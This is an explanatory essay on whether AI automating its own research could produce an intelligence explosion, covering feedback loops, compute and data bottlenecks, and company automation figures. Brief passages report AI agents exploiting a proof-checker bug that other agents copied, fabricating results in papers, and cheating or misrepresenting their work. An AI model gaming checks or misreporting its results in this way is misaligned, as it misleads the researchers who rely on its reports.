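Both models leave out that chip progress has required more and more researchers and money, that faster designers do not speed up factories in the same proportion, and that physics limits how fast a chip can be. The models are still useful because they show which part of the process would have to keep shrinking.

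### What sets the generation time

AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. The quickest involve the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a way to check its work. A model can rewrite its scaffold and use the new version within seconds. Improving the pretraining process takes months. Ord estimates that it would take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise puts the shortest delays in software and the longest in building chip factories.

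A very short loop will not drive an explosion if it soon runs out of improvements. Ord expects that a model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will make some gains and then stall, because the model does not change. Reinforcement learning after pretraining does change the model, so it leaves more room for improvement. Eth and Davidson noted in Forethought's study of automated AI research that in early 2025 this stage was much shorter than pretraining, but was already getting longer and contributing more to capability.

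Ord's result does not depend on AI progress coming in separate generations, which suits real projects, where researchers keep improving algorithms while the last model is still training. He also considers a continuous equation in which today's rate of progress depends on the level of AI some time earlier. If that delay is fixed, growth can still be super-exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

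### Does retraining block an explosion?

A better pretraining method helps only once someone has trained a model with it. If every new model needs months of training, AI systems might find improvements much faster than they could use them.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the company can train for a third of the time and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into 8 months. Their condition for an explosion is therefore that the returns to research stay above 1 while the runs keep getting shorter. They leave open whether both can happen, because gains used to shorten training can't also make models more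 capable.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow the acceleration. For his middle case, he assumed that without retraining, software would have to double in efficiency about five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If a single doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace, the company now needs two.

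That estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI took over the research. Davidson also built a simple model in which automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half of the computing power goes into finding better algorithms and half into training. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity in this model.

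| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time, but the process still accelerates in every case. The delay could be longer in practice, because training in the model can continue from earlier work, while a company might have to start over with each new design.

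The finite dates also depend on training time shrinking towards zero. Ord expects it to stop shrinking at some minimum, which would end singular growth early. In his account, retraining does not prevent an acceleration, but this minimum would eventually turn it into steady exponential growth unless some other kind of improvement kept shortening the loop.

### Which quantity would reach infinity?

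Whether growth looks explosive can depend on what people choose to measure. Suppose that an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and that its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its accuracy rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten months. An engineer might instead report the average number of tasks between failures. That figure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and goes to infinity in the tenth month. Its graph is a hyperbola, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

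Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, one that disappears under a different choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing became infinite there. Similarly, if METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, became infinite, the model would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas. Ord suggests that even infinite computational efficiency might not bring general superintelligence, because performance could level off on work that a computer cannot check.

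How fast growth appears also depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 a year. Both descriptions are correct. Taking the logarithm of a measure can make super-exponential growth look exponential, but it cannot hide a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale therefore matters less for whether growth is singular than for whether it is super-exponential.

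The philosopher David Thorstad begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* by requiring anyone who defends the hypothesis to specify what quantity will grow. He also rejects Bostrom's suggestion that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad argues that huge improvements in hardware had produced much slower growth in intelligence. This is a serious objection to treating faster chips as greater intelligence, but it depends on a numerical scale for intelligence, and Ord points out that nobody has agreed on one.

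The same difficulty affects recent evidence. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that this finding uses the company's internal capability index. Outsiders cannot easily compare that index with the public Epoch index. On the Epoch index, a steady rise already corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, so a steeper line would mean faster exponential growth.

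### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, the growth rate stops rising. If each generation still multiplies capability by about the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. If each generation only adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Eventually the room for improvement runs out and capability levels off.

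A singular equation could describe the accelerating phase well and still be wrong about where it leads. In the chip example with a three-month floor, someone who studied only the first 45 months would predict infinite speed three months later. World population is a real example. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which gives a hyperbola. But that growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

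Anthropic's doubled pace would fit the start of the accelerating phase, but other explanations are possible. *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025. Still, one increase in pace cannot show how far the generation time will fall, which determines the speed of the later exponential phase.

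Ord's result makes infinitely fast growth less likely, but it does not make the transition safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the growth curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. In his introduction to Naam's sceptical article, the economics writer Noah Smith similarly argues that AI will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects whether or not there is a singularity.

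## What could slow the loop or stop it?

A loop that looks strong enough on paper could still run short of chips to test ideas on, data to train on or reliable ways of telling which changes are improvements. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, list seven frictions that could slow the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- Training data runs short.
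- The money, chips and energy for further growth run short.
- Today's neural networks turn out to be the wrong kind of system.
- Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones.
- Nobody can measure ability beyond the human level well enough to guide further improvement.
- Governments or companies slow AI down deliberately.

They suggest a possible remedy for each friction but don't say which frictions would stop progress and which would only slow it. Their list has no separate item for computing power for experiments, the most debated obstacle to a software explosion.

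### Experiments need chips

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a machine learning idea will work, so they train models to find out. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a laboratory that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. The interviewers concluded that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back, even with 900 times as much thinking.

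How much a shortage of chips would slow the loop depends on whether thinking and computing are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for the shortage by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas early. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other, so a laboratory that adds researchers without adding chips will gain little.

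Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. A standard formula for research effort is F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute, L is labour and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start, and a laboratory then gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
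|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times | none |
| 1 | about 32 times | none |
| 0.8 | about 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.7 | about 4.5 times | about 5 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Economists have found values of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, automation could still make it several times as fast, but the speed-up would not last. Once research effort is near its limit, more AI researchers add almost nothing, and progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

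Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies have bought. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers' work with compute should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. They collected 27 observations of staff, wages, compute and chip prices, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

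Using raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But an experiment large enough to be useful in 2016 might reveal little about a 2024 model. So they made a second estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

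The two results conflict because raw compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. By either measure, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. They were switching to something that had become cheaper if the input is raw compute, but paying more and more for something they could not do without if the input is large experiments.

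The data don't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their raw-compute estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. With a different method, it fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

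Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked out the intermediate case, an elasticity of exactly 1. In this case extra labour always helps, but its effect shrinks in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two thirds, after some adjustments to OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. This cuts the effective returns to research to a third. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of its range is only just above 1. So even on the most favourable published estimate, a moderate dependence on compute is enough to make the loop fade.

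They also distrust the estimates they started from. One measure of research effort was a count of papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each discovers. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

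The compute objection has good replies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing in AI research more easily than capital and labour can replace each other elsewhere, and that there is a good chance that chips would not slow an explosion until its late stages. Some historical evidence supports this. Computing power for experiments has grown far faster than research staff, and if each were of little use without more of the other, companies should have found most of the extra chips nearly useless. Better algorithms also stretch the supply of chips, because a laboratory can run twice as many tests if each needs half the computation. Both replies are much weaker, however, if useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

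### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If researchers can learn what they need from tests at a thousandth of full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this would not change whether the loop sustains itself. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

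According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), careful researchers can already use small runs to compare model designs, but such runs are much less reliable for choosing training data. An AI agent described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) got opposite results from a small model and a larger one. Mixup, a technique that trains an image classifier on blends of two pictures, lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised accuracy by 0.77 points in a model nearly four times as large. The agent had reused the small model's settings for the larger one without checking them, and tested them again only when a person told it to. The larger model also had to recognise 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

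Chips may not be the scarcest input for today's agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a coding agent repeated its research projects on much faster chips, and the average score that an automated reviewer gave its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's weakness was experiment design. That weakness could also help explain why, in Naam's figures from OpenAI, AI use per researcher grew far faster than the number of experiments. But the agent's projects were small, and an agent that designed better experiments would probably run short of chips sooner.

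### Running out of text

AI developers' demand for training text has grown faster than people can write it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable text could run out within this decade. Pictures, sound and especially video would last longer, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

AI can produce unlimited text, but training on it carelessly makes models worse. Each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output, so rare things disappear. If a fact appears in one out of 10,000 documents and the next model trains on 10,000 such documents, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. Later models in the chain then can't recover it. Genewein and colleagues report that models repeatedly trained this way have plateaued and then degenerated.

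DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero avoided this by improving its output before learning from it. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. The program then searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network's first suggestion. It trained the network to predict the move chosen by the search and the eventual winner, which made the next search more effective. Although the program generated all the games itself, the moves it learned from were usually better than those the network could produce without the search. The rules of the game also determined who had won, so the results could correct the network when it overrated a losing strategy.

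A language model can do something similar by reasoning at length or making many attempts at a problem, then training on the best results. Genewein and colleagues think this could supply much of the missing data, along with simulations and the work that agents do for millions of users. Generating data this way takes extra computation, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert from its experiments. Solving the data shortage could therefore make the compute shortage worse.

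The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what looks like progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, the supply of data matters more. Cunningham and colleagues think companies can gain only once from better filtering of web text. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, because AI systems could help build the tasks that later models practise on. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI could check data and write more varied problems, so an explosion might be possible even if most progress came from data.

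Results so far suggest that the data shortage is manageable where a computer can check the answers. For example, Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements from 2026 includes an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. There is much less evidence that models can generate their own training data for tasks such as running a company, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

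### Telling improvements from mistakes

Any self-improving process has to keep the changes that help and discard the rest. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a model, of which 10 are real improvements. A test that passes all 10, but also 5% of the useless changes, will accept about 60 changes, about 50 of them useless. Faster researchers would produce more useless changes as well as more improvements. Worse, a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find changes that exploit faults in the test.

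Genewein and colleagues doubt that current evaluation methods will keep up with AI. Models are reaching the top of existing benchmarks faster and faster, and once AI surpasses people, evaluators can no longer check its answers against an expert's. Formal proof checking can fail too. In one simulated conference, AI agents worked on increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures, and one of them discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

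The problem is worse in ordinary research, where there is no proof checker. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, automated reviewers rated papers by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did, and the papers contained a good deal of fabrication. If a laboratory trained its next research agents on such ratings, it would reward them for inventing results. Agents also still do badly at open-ended research, as Buntz (2026) reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

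To keep tests from becoming too easy as AI systems improve, developers could have the systems write new tests or compete with each other. They could also judge the systems on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, where success is harder to fake, but feedback would then be rare and slow. Feedback on algorithmic efficiency is fairly good, because a company can measure how much computation a model needs to predict text to a given accuracy. A loop could therefore get reliable feedback about efficiency but very little about wider abilities.

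### Spurts that fade

AI is likely to speed up some parts of its own development before others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a burst of progress that dies away. In their example, a model depends on two processes whose compute costs add together:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of a process that AI cannot improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of one that it can.

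Suppose a system has two processes that each use 50 units of compute, for a total of 100. If AI doubles the efficiency of the second process, the total falls to 75, so the whole system becomes a third more efficient. Once the second process is ten times as efficient as at the start, the total is 55, and doubling its efficiency again lowers the total only to 52.5, which makes the system about 5% more efficient. Even if the second process needed no compute, the system would be only twice as efficient as at the start.

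A spurt can also end when an algorithm nears its natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network, which researchers may have to test with expensive training runs. A spurt and the start of a lasting acceleration could therefore look the same for a while. AI might also learn to improve the process it had helped less, starting another spurt before the first one fades.

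### Better algorithms without wider ability

Progress in AI's wider abilities could slow down while algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes 10% less time than the one before but adds 20% less to a broad measure of ability. The first doubling takes 6 months and adds 10 points, the second takes 5.4 months and adds 8, and the third takes about 4.9 months and adds 6.4. Progress in broad ability therefore slows from about 1.7 points a month to 1.3. According to Cunningham and colleagues, broad ability accelerates only if the efficiency loop is strong enough to outweigh any decline in how much each further efficiency gain adds to broad ability.

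They think such a fall is plausible because ordinary scaling may be enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds it back in messier work. But a narrow system could still discover something with wide effects. If it found a way for models to learn from a few examples while in use, a shortage of data would matter much less everywhere.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* was even more sceptical about the near future. It predicted that AI would become reliable at many more tasks without being intelligent enough to transform any one field. Mathematics already looks like an exception. Programming may be another, since Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI ported a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Both fields fit the pattern that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because a computer can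 check much of the work.

### Harder research and missing concepts

Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to a study that Genewein and colleagues cite. They reply that AI systems that do research are much easier to multiply than human researchers. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many of these systems after little more than a year. However, that growth rate includes better chips and rising investment. If only algorithmic efficiency improved, tripling each year, the same increase would take about two and a half years. The additional systems would also supply only the thinking that research requires, not the experiments.

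The current approach to AI may itself have a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues agree that just making pretrained networks larger will not produce superintelligence, but they note that developers have already added reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning, and may be able to keep extending the method. If developers can't, even AI below human level could help people look for a replacement.

One of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that models cannot form basic concepts of their own because they learn from concepts that people have already put into words. For example, Genewein and colleagues think a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The recent proofs do not show whether models can form such concepts, because solving a problem that people have stated is different from finding the concepts needed to state it. If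 AI had to develop new concepts by observing the physical world, progress would depend on the speed of experiments.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) bases a broader sceptical argument on the time that experiments take. In its model, intelligence is the probability of picking the most promising hypothesis instead of choosing one at random, and it has no effect on how long a test takes. When almost all hypotheses are useless, an agent with a probability of 90% makes progress about nine times as fast as one with a probability of 10%. In the paper's simulations, even a perfect agent took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times as fast.

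The limit on intelligence follows largely from Luuk's definition, since a score capped at 100% can never be more than ten times a score of 10%. His agents also cannot invent a test that takes fewer resources. The argument is most convincing for biology or manufacturing, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work is less constrained. AI research lies in between, because it is digital but some of its most important tests are training runs that last months.

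### Arguments against the whole idea

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of sustained accelerating growth need unusually strong evidence, because ideas get harder to find and growth usually meets bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption, since growth in finite systems typically levels off into an S-shaped curve long before reaching infinity. Nothing since 2024 has refuted Thorstad. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, but the company was still adding chips. The weakness of his argument is that it leaves open when growth would slow, which could be after several years' worth of progress in a few months.

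*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of growth in intelligence is effort divided by difficulty, and supposes that both rise in proportion to intelligence. An AI that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, but each improvement is twice as hard. It therefore gains the same amount of intelligence each year as before, so growth is linear and there is no explosion.

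Benthall then asks how a system could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could not usefully change its initial assumptions without new evidence, which it would have to get by interacting with the world. He concludes that software improvements alone cannot take a system very far, although he does not regard the argument as decisive.

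These limits exist, but AI has turned out to be far from reaching them. Cunningham and colleagues note that, thanks to better algorithms, matching GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. AlphaZero also became far stronger without new outside evidence, because the rules of a game contain everything a player needs and the difficulty lies in working out their consequences. Benthall's point about data has held up better in areas such as medicine, where calculation cannot replace finding out what happens to patients.

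In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi argued that the historical record contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. El Louadi wrote that self-improvement experiments had brought modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people had conceived every major new design. Annual investment had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

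The exam scores are poor evidence, because nobody can score above 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach it. The claim about self-improvement was more accurate and is still partly true. In 2026 Claude could not yet develop its successor alone, but it was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, so people no longer directed all of the work. Before El Louadi wrote, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had already found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu mention. El Louadi also counts sixty years without an explosion as evidence against one, but for most of that time no machine could do AI research.

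## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

AI systems now write most of the code and run many of the experiments at the companies that develop them, while people choose the problems, judge the results and decide what goes into the next model. The effect on the speed of research is harder to establish, because companies mostly publish figures on how much of the work AI does, and these are far higher than the gain in speed.

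### What the companies count

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development (R&D) in August 2026. The figure comes from a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company calculates by going through internal records, such as Slack messages, and rating the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

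In February, Claude had reached AL4 for less than 1% of the work. By August, AI did at least large chunks of the work for more than 90% of Anthropic's research, including the 26% that Claude led, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). None of the measured work was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

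Later accounts sometimes overstate these figures. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the 26% as work that AI completed "autonomously" under high-level supervision, but Anthropic's definition requires AI to complete only most of a task. The index also measures AI's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and a hundred routine tasks may contribute less to progress than one decision about what to include in a training run.

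In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, with a person directing it, can do clearly specified research work, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's systems as "routinely" completing tasks of that length. OpenAI's own records don't support that description. Even among the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which its agents succeeded, people had to step in at least once in more than half.

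The company also reports how much its researchers use agents. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay. These figures measure the time and computing that go into research rather than its results, and an hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

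A better sign that the agents help is that OpenAI's researchers ask one another fewer technical questions. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team stopped holding regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments, because few people came. However, the agents' work is still mostly practical. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type, writing code was the largest category in January. Troubleshooting and monitoring training runs then grew considerably, but high-level planning remained a very small share.

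### How long a task can AI finish alone?

Company records reflect both the AI's ability and the habits of the people using it. METR measures ability separately by testing agents on a fixed set of tasks. It times skilled people on each task, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means tasks that take a person two hours, even if the agent finishes them in ten minutes.

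In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to figures that Anthropic cites. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours. The eightfold rise in the second year is a doubling every four months. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, to be "at least" 16 hours.

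METR could not be more precise because the test had become too easy. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measurements take people eight hours or less. METR has been building longer ones. When a model completes nearly every task, its horizon depends on a few of the longest ones, so a little luck can change it a lot.

The 50% reliability standard is also lenient for work that people want to delegate. The task lengths that Naam compared at 80% reliability were much shorter, especially for OpenAI's real research tasks. Those tasks may be less clearly specified than METR's, or may depend on knowledge that a researcher has and the agent lacks.

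### From carrying out experiments to choosing them

Tests of research skills show a similar pattern, with AI strongest where somebody else has defined success. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Original research also requires the ability to reproduce results, but in CORE-Bench the right answer is already known.

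Anthropic has also tested Claude models' judgement, using 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions when a person had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed the models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the AI's suggestion or the person's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

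This result sounds better than it is, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen a strong next step, the models' choices were better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common in real work, replacing every human choice with Mythos Preview's would improve only about 42% of them. Still, the rise from 51% to 64% took only about five months, so people's advantage in judgement may not last long.

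Some agents have handled whole projects. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. In an Anthropic project on AI safety, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Agents also sometimes cheat or misrepresent what they have done, so a person has to check their work. These weaknesses matter most in open-ended assignments like the one Buntz described, where no fixed test exposes a bad result.

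### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company introduced its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet in August the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

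These figures are compatible because the work that AI does not speed up comes to dominate the schedule. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI then does 80 days' worth of the work instantly and for free. The other 20 days of work still take 20 days, so the project is only 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

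| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does that share 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Writing code is also only part of research. If a researcher spends 30% of their time writing code and AI does 80% of that without taking any of their time, they save 24 days out of 100 and work about 1.3 times as fast. Similarly, if the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic had taken no human time, that alone would have made research at most 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from the much larger share of work that people and Claude did together.

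Amdahl's law also shows why progress could speed up sharply once AI can do nearly everything. Increasing the share of work that AI does instantly from 50% to 55% raises the maximum speedup only from 2 to 2.2 times, but increasing it from 90% to 95% raises the maximum from 10 to 20 times. Modest gains so far therefore do not show that later gains will be modest.

In practice, the remaining work can grow. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check proposed changes too and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. AI-written code may also cause extra work later. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI-written code is generally sloppier and that often nobody, including the AI, fully understands how it fits into a larger system.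 It adds that much AI research can tolerate this, because researchers often test ideas in small, self-contained projects.

People also tend to produce less valuable code when AI makes it easier to write. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because they would have it write a lot of code of little value. Estimates of the labour saved can also be misleading. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the fixes wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they did not save the company four years of labour.

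Thomas Kwa of METR is more optimistic about what the eightfold rise in code implies. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. For example, if output depends on code multiplied by other work, and code has an exponent of one third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the estimate may be too high if AI writes longer or sloppier code.

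Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes to mean roughly 40-fold. The post calls that far too pessimistic and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that about a third of research spending goes to labour implies a figure in between, because if labour has a weight of one third, it has to become eight times as productive to double progress.

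### A loop that closed and gained 1%

At least one AI system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has improved the training of the model it runs on. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to improve computer programs. A person supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini generates new versions, the test scores each one, and AlphaEvolve bases further changes on the best versions.

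Google used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, to improve one of the routines that multiply matrices during Gemini's training. The routine splits a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the pieces. This made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models.

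This did not lead to runaway growth, mainly because the gain was small. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is about one day. A routine that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% implies that the routine accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even cutting the routine's time to zero would have saved at most about 5%.

The improved training also did very little to make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. If Google used the saving to give the next model 1% more effective compute, the model would gain less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch index, at the rate of 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues use. It would find the next improvement hardly any faster, and the easiest improvement to that routine would already have been made. People also had to choose each new target and write a test for it.

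Anthropic repeats a miniature version of this exercise with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

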